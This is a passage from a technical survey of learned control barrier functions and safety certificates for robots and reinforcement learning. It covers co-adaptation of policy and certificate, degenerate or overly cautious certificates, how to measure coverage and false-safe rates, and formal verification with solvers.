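so a training step moves the action in whatever direction makes h rise faster. The same step also changes the value and slope of h at that state. The certificate can even escape the term altogether, because once h is negative at the offending state, the third term no longer covers it.

In the car example, a violation can therefore disappear because the car brakes harder (a larger b) or because the certificate requires more distance (a larger c), and both reduce the loss equally.

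### How the two networks adapt to each other

If a robot on a line has its velocity as its action, ẋ = u, and its policy always outputs zero, then ḣ = h′(x) · 0 = 0. This is at least −αh wherever h ≥ 0, so the rate condition holds for every h. The certificate only has to be positive at the starting states and negative in the failure set, which is easy. Without the reference term, standing still therefore minimises the loss, apart from a small penalty that the margin m leaves where h is close to zero. The certificate is correct because a robot that never moves never hits anything, but the robot does not do its task.

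For a machine with momentum, the certificate can also be wrong. If the car starts parked and the policy never moves it, every state in the training data has v = 0 and u = 0, so ḣ is again zero for every h, and even h = d passes. Anyone who then used h = d to judge a faster policy would classify a car 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s as safe.

Qin and colleagues collect their data by running the current policies, with random actions 5% of the time, because the states that matter are those the robots will meet in use. They prove a bound on how often the learned policy and certificate violate the barrier conditions on new trajectories. As they point out, the bound covers only trajectories drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They argue that the difference between the training data and new trajectories becomes negligible once the policy stops changing, but leave a proof to future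 work. As the policy gets safer, the data also contain fewer collisions, so there are fewer examples for the failure-set term in the loss.

The two networks can also share an error in the dynamics model. If the model has the wrong braking limit from the previous section, the certificate h = d − v²/4 and a policy that brakes as late as the model allows satisfy the rate condition exactly in the model, but the real car crashes. When only the certificate has this error, a cautious policy may still brake early enough. Joint training can remove that protection, because the policy learns from the same model that it can brake late.

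Actuator limits cause a similar problem. If the policy network's output is unbounded, joint training may produce a safe set that the policy can maintain only with actions beyond those limits. Bounding the output of the policy's last layer prevents this if the bounds match the real actuators.

### A certificate for one policy, and a CBF for any proposal

The car example also shows that two kinds of certificate are in use. A barrier certificate in the narrow sense applies to a closed loop: if the machine follows this particular policy from a certified state, it stays in the certified set. A CBF requires only that each certified state has some allowed action that keeps the machine in the set. Luo and Ma (2021) draw this distinction in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. They explain that CBFs are often used to find a safe action, while their method uses barrier certificates because it treats the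 policy and the dynamics model as one closed system.

For the car, the CBF h = d − v²/2 is not a certificate for the policy that brakes at 0.5 m/s², because h falls at the rate v/2 under that policy. The more cautious h = d − v² certifies the policy because it stays constant as the car brakes.

Now suppose someone fine-tunes the policy for comfort, and it brakes at 0.4 m/s² instead. Under the new policy, d − v² falls at the rate 0.2v. A car at 2 m/s and 4 m from the wall was on the edge of the certified set and would have stopped just in time. It now needs 5 m. A small change in the weights was enough to void the proof, because the proof depended on the policy's own actions. The new policy is not necessarily unsafe, but it needs a new check. (A policy fine-tuned to brake harder would have kept its certificate.)

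The function d − v² remains a valid CBF throughout, because the brakes can still do what the old policy did. More generally, if h certifies a policy that respects the actuator limits, h is also a CBF, because that policy supplies a safe action at each state. A designer replacing the policy can therefore keep a frozen copy of the old one as the fallback and use h to filter the new one's actions. This only works if h is sound over the whole certified set. If training checked h only at states the old policy visited, the new policy may reach states where h was never checked.

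### Small systems with known dynamics

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, sample a grid over the whole state space, so training doesn't depend on which states the policy visits. Their controller has one hidden layer of 5 neurons, and their certificate has one of 10. They require h to rise strictly at the boundary of the certified set (in their notation, B falls) and apply the rate term only in a narrow band around that boundary.

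The main example is a car that drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight path. The state is its distance from the path and its heading error. The car starts within 1 unit of the path and must stay within 5. The grid has 256 × 256 points. The first pair of networks, trained without a margin in the rate term, failed a formal check of the conditions between the grid points. After fine-tuning with a margin of 0.01, the pair passed.

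The verified controller was safe but bad at its task, because the car settled far from the path. A car driving parallel to the path is stationary in the coordinates the loss uses, since its distance and heading error stay constant, and nothing in the loss favoured returning to the path. Requiring a larger margin in the failure set brought the car closer, but it still ended up more than 0.5 units away.

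Zhao and colleagues then added two stability terms. One penalises states more than 0.1 from the target where the system changes more slowly than 0.05 per unit of time. The other penalises movement at the target. With both terms, the car converged to the path. The first term directly rules out standing still away from the target, but it doesn't constrain the direction of movement, so a car that weaves around the path forever would also satisfy it.

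The method also handled a pendulum, an oscillator, a bicycle that has to balance and an abstract system with three state variables. Average training time ranged from 26 seconds for the car to 15 minutes for the abstract system. In 7 of the 25 recorded runs, training failed at least once and restarted from new random weights. The formal check took up to 101 minutes, even though the networks were tiny. A grid with 256 points per variable would be infeasible for a drone with eight state variables, because it would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ points.

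### Many robots

Qin and colleagues work with such drones and give each one its own certificate, which depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. If every drone satisfies its own rate condition, the whole group is safe. They call this a contract among the drones. The rate condition also depends on how the neighbours move, and they estimate this effect during training from the change in h between successive time steps. Whether a certificate holds therefore depends on the other drones' policies too, so replacing one drone's policy can void its neighbours' certificates.

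The deployed system also corrects the policy's actions with a safety filter built on the learned certificate. If an action violates the rate condition, the filter adjusts it by gradient descent until the condition holds or the iterations run out.

The team trained the networks with eight drones, then copied the networks to test with up to 1,024 drones. The safety rate is the share of time that a drone keeps the required distance.

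| Task | Drones | Safety rate, policy alone | Safety rate with corrections | Steps with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 9.6% |
| Maze | 32 | 98.69% | 99.87% | 14.2% |
| Maze | 1,024 | 97.41% | 99.56% | 16.6% |
| Tunnel | 8 | 99.92% | 99.98% | 7.3% |
| Tunnel | 32 | 98.66% | 99.88% | 12.7% |
| Tunnel | 1,024 | 97.27% | 99.46% | 14.9% |

The policies scale well, but the certificate does not hold for them. A policy's action is corrected only when it breaks the rate condition, and this happened at about one step in six with 1,024 drones in the maze and almost one step in ten with eight drones. Qin and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to generalisation error, meaning that the conditions may fail at new states although they hold at all the training samples.

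The safety rates are also averages over time. In the maze with 1,024 drones, a rate of 99.56% means that four or five drones on average are too close to something at any moment. Without corrections, the average is about 27. A group of motionless drones that started far enough apart would score 100%, so the safety rate should be reported with a measure of task performance. The team gives each robot 10 points for reaching its goal and subtracts 1 for entering the dangerous set. With 32 robots, their method stayed high on both measures, while the competing methods did much worse.

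The comparison with those methods is uneven. Qin and colleagues' method uses the exact dynamics, which the model-free reinforcement learning baselines did not have, but the baselines received about a thousand times as much data.

### Learning the dynamics as well

Luo and Ma drop the assumption that the dynamics are known. Their method, CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), needs an initial policy that is safe, though it may earn almost no reward. It then repeats four steps:

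1. Collect data by trying noisy versions of the policy's action. The machine executes one whose predicted next states are all certified. If there is none, it executes the policy's own action.
2. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the data.
3. Hold the policy fixed and train a certificate for it.
4. Hold the certificate fixed and train the policy for reward, on the condition that the certificate still covers it.

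The certificate has a form that satisfies two of the three barrier conditions whatever the network's weights are:

h(s) = 1 − softplus(g(s) − g(s₀)) − B(s).

Here g is the network and s₀ is the starting state. Softplus is log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. B is a hand-written function that is close to 0 at ordinary safe states and above 1 in the failure set. At the starting state, h is about 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and in the failure set it is always negative. That leaves only the rate condition, which in discrete time requires every state predicted to follow a certified state to be certified too.

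CRABS uses counterexamples to train for this condition. A sampler maintains a set of certified states and moves them towards states with the worst predicted next value of h. Step 3 uses these states to correct the certificate, and step 4 uses states found in the same way to correct the policy. The search can therefore find violations at states the policy has never visited. Another term in the loss discourages the certified set from shrinking between rounds.

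Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with a pendulum or a cart and pole, with two to four state variables. In three of them, the reward encourages the policy to approach the safety limits. In the Swing task, for example, the policy earns more the further the pole tilts, but the episode ends if the pole tilts beyond 1.5 radians, just short of horizontal. Over four runs per task, CRABS had no violations during training. The other methods, which included SQRL and constrained policy optimisation, had many violations on every task, and even on the simple pendulum they needed at least 80 unsafe runs to learn. SQRL and Recovery RL had also received 40,000 steps of safe and unsafe data beforehand, and violations in that data were not counted. However, ordinary SAC earned the most reward on both cart tasks.

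Zero violations in 16 runs is strong evidence for a method of this kind, but if the tasks are comparable, the true violation rate could still be as high as about one run in six at 95% confidence. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee. The certificate is only as reliable as the ensemble, whose spread they call a coarse approximation of the true uncertainty. They also found it harder to learn an accurate model as the number of state variables grew, and left larger systems as an open problem.

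A newer method, *NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025; not the group that verified the path-following car), learns the certificate in the same way as a critic. It defines a signal that is 0 at ordinary states and a negative number D in the failure set. The certificate H is the expected discounted sum of this signal under the current policy, so H is zero at exactly the states from which the policy never fails, and negative elsewhere.

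The next policy must then maximise the return under a constraint. In its simplest form, the constraint is that any step from a state where the current policy is safe must lead to another such state. A policy that obeys this never leaves the old safe set, so the new safe set contains the old one. The paper proves that the safe sets grow until they reach the largest possible one, and that the return never falls on states that are already safe. The proof assumes an exact H and an exact search over all policies at every state. The paper notes that gradient-based training usually finds only a local optimum, with a smaller safe set.

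An exact H is hard to learn because, as with SQRL's critic, discounting shrinks the effect of distant crashes. In the paper's vertical take-off aircraft task, D is −0.1, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 300 steps ahead gives H ≈ −0.005. A small network error would be enough to make that state look safe. Many states near the boundary may therefore be false-safe.

### Remedies for co-adaptation

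One remedy is to separate the updates of the two networks. CRABS alternates between them. NLBAC updates both at every step but gives the certificate a higher learning rate so that it can keep up with the policy. More importantly, NLBAC applies the gradient of the safety constraint only to the policy and trains the certificate only on observed failures, so training can no longer remove a violation by reshaping the certificate. Neither schedule protects against errors in the dynamics model, since NLBAC, like CRABS, uses learned dynamics to predict the next state in the constraint.

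Freezing the certificate is more drastic. The policy then has to adapt to a fixed h, which is also easier for the designer to check, but any errors in h remain. Luo and Ma tried a version of CRABS with a hand-designed barrier that they never updated, and it earned little reward and had many violations. They suspect that the fallback sometimes had no action that would keep the system in the certified set. Reward training can also lead the policy to the errors in a frozen certificate, as described in the previous section.

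Counterexamples work better when training uses each one to correct the network that caused it. When the search finds a state where the rate condition fails, the policy should change if some allowed action would satisfy the condition there; otherwise, the certificate is wrong. In the car example, c = 0.5 with half braking is a fault of the policy, because full braking would satisfy the condition. With c = 0.4, the car would have to brake at 1.25 m/s², which is more than it can, so the certificate has to change. The joint loss does not distinguish between these cases. CRABS corrects the two networks in separate phases, but it does not test which one is at fault either.

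Adding a task term to the loss discourages standing still, but its weight η is hard to choose. In the example with ẋ = u, suppose the reference controller drives towards an obstacle at speed 1. With η = 0.1, standing still adds 0.1 to the loss at each sampled state, so moving is better wherever it is safe. Near the obstacle, each unit of speed towards it adds |h′| to the rate term and subtracts 0.1 from the task term, so the policy slows down only if the slope of h is steeper than 0.1. The other terms require only h ≥ 0.01 at the start and h ≤ −0.01 at the obstacle. If these are 5 m apart, a straight line with a slope of 0.004 satisfies both. Where this line crosses zero, the loss is 0.014 for driving on and 0.11 for stopping, so the policy that hits the obstacle has the lower loss. A larger margin or a heavier weight on the rate term increases the loss for the violation, but it also makes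 the policy more likely to stand still.

Some methods explicitly require progress toward the goal. NLBAC learns a second function that measures the expected future distance from the goal, and requires it to shrink by a fixed fraction at each step. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2021) combines progress and safety in one function, whereas NLBAC keeps them separate so that a designer can change the goal without retraining the safety certificate. A policy that keeps the robot still violates the progress condition everywhere except at the goal. But when an obstacle stands directly between the robot and its goal, there may be no action that satisfies both the safety and progress conditions. In the version of NLBAC with hand-designed barriers, a separate backup policy frees the robot when it gets stuck.

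## Certificates that hold trivially or certify too little

Training a policy and certificate together can produce a robot that never moves and a certificate that is correct but useless. Regardless of the policy, some certificate functions achieve a perfect training loss but provide no protection, while others are sound but cover so little of the safe region that the filter interferes with the task.

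### Constant functions

Suppose h has the same value at every state. Its slope is zero, so ḣ = 0 for every action. The table shows the joint loss from the previous section for such functions at each sampled state, with α = 1.

| Function | Margin m | Starting-state term | Failure-set term | Rate term | Actions the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all |
| h = 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | all |
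| h = −1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | none |
| h = 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.01 | 0 | all |

Without margins, a function that sets h = 0 everywhere has zero training loss. It violates the second barrier condition, which requires h to be negative in the failure set, but the loss term max(0, h) is zero whether h is zero or negative. Online, the filter's constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0, so it allows every action. A positive margin in the failure-set term is enough to exclude this function.

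That margin does not exclude a similar function that is 0 in front of the wall and −d² behind it. This function meets all three barrier conditions, yet the filter built on it lets the car drive into the wall at any speed. The conditions must therefore also require that the slope of h is nonzero wherever h = 0. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) states this requirement but does not check it, because its type of network is almost never exactly flat. A margin in the rate term also penalises the flat region, since the term equals m wherever h and ḣ are both zero.

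If h = −1 everywhere, no state is certified. The failure-set term is zero, and the rate term never applies because it covers only states where h ≥ 0. A check that every certified state has a suitable action passes because there are no certified states to check. The online filter requires ḣ ≥ 1, but ḣ is always 0, so the filter finds no allowed action at any state. Only the starting-state term rules out this function, because it requires the certificate to cover some states.

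Requiring the rate condition at every state, certified or not, also rules out h = −1, but not every empty certificate. Suppose a robot on a line with ẋ = u heads for the origin at u = −x, and let h = −x² − 0.0001. No state has h ≥ 0, so h certifies nothing. With α = 1, the rate condition is 2x² ≥ x² + 0.0001, which holds everywhere except within 1 cm of the origin. If the training samples come from a 10 m stretch, about one in 500 falls in that gap, and the loss there is at most 0.0001. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) describes the general recipe, which is to take a function that some controller can shrink exponentially and shift it by a small constant.

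The constant function h = 1 certifies every state as safe, and this error is detectable in training only if the data include failure states. Safe demonstrations include none, and joint training produces fewer as the policy improves. CRABS avoids the problem by giving h a form that is always negative on the failure set.

Learned reachability values have a constant solution too, because the training target for a state is the smaller of its margin and the value of the next state. If the network outputs −5 everywhere and no margin is lower than −5, the loss is zero and failure is classified as unavoidable from every state. Discounting removes this solution by mixing some of the current margin into the target. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the target for a car 10 m from the wall is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−5) = −4.85, so training moves the output away from −5.

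But discounting also makes the value too optimistic. A car braking fully from 2 m/s travels 2 m before it stops, but a discount rate of 1 per second reduces this distance to 1.14 m in the calculation. A car 1.5 m from the wall then has a value of +0.36, although it will crash. At a rate of 0.1 per second, the discounted distance is 1.87 m and the value is −0.37, which has the right sign. Kim and Kim lower the discount rate during training, as do So and colleagues, who lower it to zero.

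### Sound certificates that cover too little

To rule out empty certificates, designers usually specify a set of states where h must not be negative. If the set is too large, no valid certificate exists, and the network can cover the set only by violating the rate condition. If it is too small, the network may certify little more than the specified states. According to So and colleagues, earlier methods used the starting states, assumed that a suitable set was available, or ran a nominal policy for a fixed number of steps to find the states from which it stayed safe. Reachability analysis would find the largest set that works, but it also yields a certificate directly, so there would be no need to learn one.

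For the car, h = d − v² is sound but rejects every state between v²/2 and v² metres from the wall. Certificates end up too small in this way for several reasons:

- **Pessimistic labels.** If a state counts as unsafe because a mediocre policy crashed from it, the certificate excludes the state even if harder braking would have saved the car.
- **A pessimistic model.** Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of a cruise-control certificate that ignores friction. Friction helps the car brake, so the certificate is safe, but at high speed it demands much more distance than necessary.
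- **A cautious fallback.** A certificate built on a policy that brakes at half strength covers only the states which half braking can save. For the car, that gives exactly d − v².
- **Margins.** With a margin in the rate term, the exact function d − v²/2 fails at its own boundary, where full braking gives only ḣ = 0. The function d − v² passes there at any speed above m, because full braking makes it rise at the rate v. Designers also need margins to make up for optimistic errors, including those from discounting.
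- **Unfamiliar states treated as unsafe.** This protects against errors in the network, but it also excludes safe states that the data happen not to contain.

A hand-designed certificate can be even more restrictive. So et al. show that, for a system with the car's acceleration limits, the high-order CBF v ≤ γd is valid only for γ = 0, which forbids any approach.

### What a small set costs

The table compares five filters on the car from the earlier example, which accelerates fully towards a line 1 m from the wall. Both percentages are for speeds up to 4 m/s and distances up to 8 m.

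| Filter accepts | Share of true safe set covered | False-safe share of accepted states | Time from first intervention to the line | Total time to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (h = −1) | 0% | none accepted | never arrives | never arrives |
| d ≥ v² | 71% | 0% | 3.2 s | 5.7 s |
| d ≥ v²/2 (exact) | 100% | 0% | 1.7 s | 4.9 s |
| d ≥ v²/4 | 100% | 20% | 0.7 s | 4.4 s |
| Everything (h = 1) | 100% | 33% | no intervention | 4.2 s |

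The cautious filter makes the car 0.8 seconds slower than it could be without any risk. An engineer who notices this has good reason to loosen the filter. But the time keeps falling as the filter goes from too cautious to exact to unsafe, so the engineer can't tell from the return when to stop loosening it.

The policy also spends more than half of its run at the edge of the cautious set. This does no harm if the certificate for half braking is exact, but if it is learned, the policy is likely to run into places where the boundary lies too far out. A certified set can easily be too small in one region and too large in another, as Tonkens and Herbert show for a quadrotor certificate derived from a linearised model, which was too cautious at low speeds and unsafe at high ones.

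Wang and colleagues observed the loss of reward during training. In their simulation, a point robot had to reach a goal in a 4 × 4 m area with an obstacle, and PPO trained the policy with and without a neural CBF filter. Several unfiltered runs collided during training, while none of the filtered runs did. The filtered policy earned more at first, but its reward grew more slowly and levelled off lower. The team attributes this to the certified set, which was smaller than the largest possible one and so restricted exploration. Action aliasing could also have contributed. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, which a third condition trained with the exact safe set would have done.

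### Learning from the value of a policy

So and colleagues run a nominal policy from many states, record the worst margin on each run, and train a network to predict it, so they don't have to choose a safe set in advance. While the machine follows the policy, the worst margin still to come never decreases. The policy therefore supplies an action with ḣ ≥ 0 at every state, so its value function is a CBF for any α. The certified set contains exactly the states from which the policy stays safe. With half braking as the nominal policy, the method gives h = d − v².

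The second step enlarges this set. The new value function is used to filter the old policy, the filtered policy becomes the next nominal policy, and the procedure repeats. For example, half braking from 2 m/s at 3 m from the wall overshoots it by 1 m, but a filter built on d − v² with α = 10 requires full braking in that state. The theory guarantees only that the certified set won't shrink from one round to the next. In practice, it grew quickly, according to So and colleagues.

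On a system that works like the car, the certified region covered almost the whole true safe set after two rounds. The method also certified a much larger region than the alternatives on a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables, where the test policy commanded a dive into the ground. In another simulation, two quadcopters had to stay within communication range of each other and avoid a moving obstacle, and the original policy ignored both constraints. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. Some of the sampled states may have been impossible to save, so even a perfect filter might not reach zero.

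A trained network estimates these sets, and So and colleagues stress that they cannot claim any safety guarantee without verifying the rate condition. The method also needs an accurate model of the dynamics.

### Refining a certificate with reachability

Tonkens and Herbert's refineCBF method starts from an existing certificate and corrects it with reachability updates. Each update sets a state's value by the same rule as in learned reachability, assuming the machine takes the best available action. A state therefore joins the safe set if the machine can get from there into the set without a failure.

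If the updates start from d − v², a car 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s has an initial value of −1. After one second of full braking, it is 1.5 m away at 1 m/s, where d − v² is 0.5, so one second's worth of updates adds the original state to the certified set. From 2 m away, the true limit at that speed, the car needs the full two seconds of braking to reach a state where d − v² ≥ 0.

The updates can remove false-safe states but never add them. If the initial certificate is sound, every intermediate one is too, so a robot can use the filter while the computation is still running. Starting from the bare constraint d ≥ 0 lacks this advantage, because that set is too large until the updates converge. In the cruise-control example, a half-finished computation from d ≥ 0 led to unsafe behaviour, while a half-finished refinement of the cautious certificate stayed safe. The fully refined filter let the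 car hold its desired 24 m/s for longer before slowing down behind the vehicle ahead.

In all of Tonkens and Herbert's examples, the refined set came close to the largest possible one. But the method needs a grid, so it is limited to about six state variables. For the quadrotor, they dropped horizontal position and speed to reduce the model from six variables to four.

### Learned backup policies

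Some safety filters simulate a backup policy and count a state as safe if the run breaks no constraint and ends in a small backup set, where a known controller can hold the machine. Hand-designed backup policies often succeed from only a small region of states, so Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, train an additional one. Their algorithm, RLBUS (reinforcement learning backup shield), rewards this policy based on the worst margin in its simulated run, including how close the run ends to a backup set. The filter certifies any state from which at least one of the backup policies succeeds.

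This arrangement keeps errors in the learned policy from making the filter unsafe. If the policy is bad, its simulated runs fail and it adds no states to the safe set. Once the system enters a backup set, the hand-designed controller takes over, so the end of the run doesn't depend on the network. The guarantee holds only if the simulation matches the real machine.

Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on a pendulum with limited torque and two hand-designed backup policies. The task reward was highest with the pendulum at rest 0.8 radians from upright, a state that neither hand-designed policy could certify. After 100 episodes, the learned backup policy had extended the certified set to include it. Training had no violations with or without the learned backup, but returns were higher with it. SAC without a filter violated the constraints several times. The pendulum has only two state variables,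 so the test shows little about how the method scales.

### Certificates from safe demonstrations

Without a model or any examples of failure, a designer can try to keep the machine close to known safe behaviour. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) learn a barrier h from demonstrations recorded as camera images and actions. To get examples of unsafe states, they train a network to imitate the demonstrations. They then pick random actions that this network considers unlikely, use a learned dynamics model to predict the state one step later, and label that state unsafe. All three loss terms have positive margins, which rules out h = 0 everywhere.

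The rate term uses every recorded action instead of those of a single policy, which makes the range of allowed actions as large as the data permit. The table compares the barrier with a filter that blocks actions to which the imitation network assigns low probability. It gives the share of time spent in collision and the total size of the corrections, measured as the sum of squared differences between proposed and executed actions. The results for the action filter use the strictest of three thresholds.

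| Task | Filter | Time in collision | Total correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | none | 46.7% | 0 |
| Navigation | barrier | 0.3% | 109 |
| Navigation | unlikely actions blocked | 2.5% | 189 |
| Driving | none | 81.0% | 0 |
| Driving | barrier | 1.6% | 278 |
| Driving | unlikely actions blocked | 8.8% | 751 |

The barrier did better on both measures, though each figure comes from only 20 simulated runs. Blocking unlikely actions stops harmless ones too, whereas a barrier only has to block actions that lead out of the set. Castañeda and colleagues note that they cannot guarantee the machine stays in any particular set, because training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points.

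A barrier learned from demonstrations can't certify much beyond what the demonstrators did. If they never drove fast near a wall, the filter will treat doing so as unsafe, even where the car could easily stop.

### Rewarding a filter for allowing more

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, expand this limit as they collect data. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains an ensemble of dynamics models and treats states where the models disagree as failures. A filter trained on the ensemble's predictions keeps the machine in the region that is safe and familiar. The task policy explores with the filter active, and the new data enlarge the familiar region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

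The filter is itself a policy, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every step inside the region and a large penalty for leaving it. A filter that allows almost nothing can get the maximum reward because this reward, like a barrier loss without a starting-state term, doesn't penalize overly restrictive solutions.

To close the gap, the team penalizes restrictive filters during training. The filter outputs a vector u that defines which actions are allowed, and the length of u, between 0 and 1, measures how restrictive the filter is. For a machine with a single action between −1 and 1, the allowed share of the range is exactly 1 − |u|, so a length of 0.1 allows 90% of the range. Training subtracts a constant c times the length from the filter's objective, so among equally safe filters the least restrictive scores best.

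Removing this term in a cart-and-pole task still gave a valid filter, but the task policy performed worse, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the filter was needlessly restrictive. So and colleagues object to a similar term in an earlier neural CBF method because it is non-zero even for the best possible certificate, so its weight trades the size of the set against satisfying the barrier conditions. The same applies to c. If c is too large, the filter may allow unsafe actions to reduce the penalty.

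On both the cart task and a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, the complete method failed during training at least a hundred times less often than the other methods. However, a model-based learner without a safety mechanism earned higher returns on both. The complete method's return stopped improving on the walking robot, and Eisele and colleagues identify the slow growth of the familiar region in high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

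### Measuring a certificate

No single number in the car's table is enough to judge a filter, because a filter that accepts no states has no false-safe states, and one that accepts every state covers the whole safe set. Studies should therefore report coverage and the false-safe rate together, but papers on neural certificates often show the certified set only as a plot.

Coverage also depends on the region where it is measured. The filter d ≥ v² covers 71% of the safe states within 8 m of the wall but 94% of those within 50 m, because any reasonable certificate accepts nearly every state far from the wall. For systems too large for a grid, the true safe set is unknown, but a designer can still run the best available avoiding policy from states the filter rejects. If many of these runs stay safe, the filter is too cautious.

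The false-safe rate should be measured on the states a certificate accepts, including those that a reward-trained policy visits. A low rate of violated conditions on a uniform grid is weaker evidence. In a pendulum test by Wang and colleagues, the 2021 neural Lyapunov-barrier method violated the rate condition at about 13 of a million grid points. A conventional reachability solver violated it at about 64 but certified a much larger set.

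The intervention rate should be reported with the size of the corrections, and it should not be zero. Even the exact filter intervenes for the last 1.7 seconds before the line, because the policy proposes unsafe actions. An intervention is needless only if the proposed action would have kept the machine in the true safe set.

The return lost to a filter should be measured against the best safe policy. With the exact filter, the car reaches the line in 4.9 seconds, the fastest time possible for a car that can still stop before the wall. The unfiltered car takes 4.2 seconds, but it reaches the line too fast to stop.

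## Proving that a learned certificate holds

Testing a certificate at a million states can reveal errors, but it can't rule out errors at the states in between. This gap matters more for a filter than for most neural networks, because reward training moves the policy towards any error that increases reward. A proof covers every state in a region, so it holds wherever in that region the policy goes.

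A low training loss does not prove that a certificate holds, even with a large sample, because the loss is an average and a single bad stretch of boundary can let the machine leave the safe set. The rate condition also depends on the network's slope, which can be badly wrong where its value is almost right. For example, adding 0.01·sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. The condition depends on the actuator limits too, because it requires an action that the machine can take.

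The actuator limits are the easier part. If the dynamics are control-affine, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, then

ḣ = ∇h·f + (∇h·g)·u,

which is linear in the action u. If every component of u has its own lower and upper limit, the best action puts each component at one of its limits, and a verifier can work it out directly. What remains is to search for a state where even the best action is not enough.

### A check by hand

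Suppose a state x follows ẋ = x + u, where u is the control input, and must stay between −1 and 1. Without control, x drifts away from zero faster the further it gets. The candidate certificate h = 1 − |x| is a small neural network, since |x| is the sum of two ReLU units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). For positive x, the slope of h is −1, so ḣ = −x − u.

If the actuator can deliver |u| ≤ 1, the best action is u = −1 at x = 1 and u = 1 at x = −1. Both give ḣ = 0, so the condition holds at both edges. Inside the set, the largest achievable ḣ is 1 − |x|, which is never negative, so the certificate is sound.

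With |u| ≤ 0.8, the best action at x = 1 gives ḣ = −0.2, so the condition fails. The drift is stronger than the actuator beyond |x| = 0.8. A state starting at x = 0.9 reaches 1 after 0.69 seconds, even with the actuator pushing back at its limit. The true safe set is |x| ≤ 0.8, so a fifth of the states that h certifies are false-safe.

The share of false-safe states can be much larger than the share that violate the rate condition. With the usual term αh, the condition is 0.8 − |x| + α(1 − |x|) ≥ 0. For α = 1 it fails where |x| > 0.9, which is 10% of the certified set. For α = 9 it fails only where |x| > 0.98, which is 2% of the set. In both cases a fifth of the set is false-safe. A hundred random samples would all miss that 2% about one time in eight, and without a margin the training loss would then be exactly zero.

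### Searching for counterexamples with a solver

A solver can do this kind of check for larger networks. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, combine one with training in a loop. They use an SMT solver (for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. In their notation, B is at most 0 at safe states. After each round of training, the solver looks for a state that meets any of these descriptions:

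- a starting state with B > 0,
- an unsafe state with B ≤ 0, or
- a state with B = 0 where B is rising.

If no state violates the certificate's conditions, the certificate is proven. Otherwise the solver returns a violating state, the learner adds it to the training data, and training resumes. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

The third condition is the hard one for both the learner and the solver. A random sample almost never lands exactly on B = 0, so the learner trains on a belt of states around it. Training could then reduce the loss by reshaping B until the belt contained no samples, and in practice this happened whatever the belt's width. Peruffo and colleagues solved this by rewarding samples in the belt where B falls, instead of penalising those where it rises. For the solver, they check the third condition only if the first two hold. They also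 make each counterexample more informative by scattering points around it and moving them to where the violation is worst.

The choice of solver affects what a failed check means. Z3 gives exact answers but handles only polynomials, so most of the networks use polynomial activation functions. dReal also handles exponentials and trigonometric functions, but only up to a numerical tolerance. If dReal finds no solution, none exists, but a solution it finds may be spurious. A spurious counterexample does no harm in this loop because it only adds a training sample.

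The loop is sound, but it may never finish. On eight benchmarks it finished after one or two rounds, except for a system that switches between two sets of dynamics, which took eight. The largest benchmark had eight state variables. Training took 96 seconds and the solver's check took 75 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for a check with six variables. However, the network for the largest benchmark had two neurons with linear activations, so the certificate was a flat plane dividing the state space in two.

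Starting from few samples and adding counterexamples greatly reduced the computation needed. For an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, the loop needed 500 samples, 20 seconds of training and 0.01 seconds of checking. An earlier method, from the group that verified the path-following car, sampled the state space uniformly and called the solver only at the end. It needed 2.1 million samples and 53 minutes of training, and its check took 17 minutes on a more powerful computer.

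Numerical optimisation can produce false certificates even without a neural network if no solver checks the result. Peruffo and colleagues also tried sum-of-squares programming, the standard way to find polynomial certificates by convex optimisation. It found candidates for five of the eight benchmarks. Z3 confirmed one, refuted another and ran out of time on the other three.

In 2021, Abate, Peruffo and others released Fossil, a software tool for this kind of synthesis. The benchmarks in the 2020 paper have no free control input, so each proof applies to one closed loop. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025), an overview of the field, describes later work by Edwards and colleagues, who train a control law together with its certificate and then verify the pair.

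### Checking every linear piece

General-purpose solvers scale poorly on ReLU networks because each neuron adds a case distinction. On a benchmark with only two state variables, dReal checked a barrier with 32 ReLU neurons in 1.3 seconds but gave no answer within three hours for one with 64. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023), which reports these results, uses the structure of the network instead.

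A ReLU network is linear on each region of the state space where the same neurons are active. In the hand example there are two regions, x > 0 and x < 0. The machine can leave the certified set only through its edge, so the verifier needs to check only the regions that contain part of the edge h = 0. Zhang and colleagues find and check them in three steps:

1. Divide the state space into boxes, compute lower and upper bounds on h in each box, and keep the boxes where h could be zero.
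2. In each of these boxes, work out which neurons could switch on or off. List the possible combinations, and use linear programs to discard those that don't occur on the edge.
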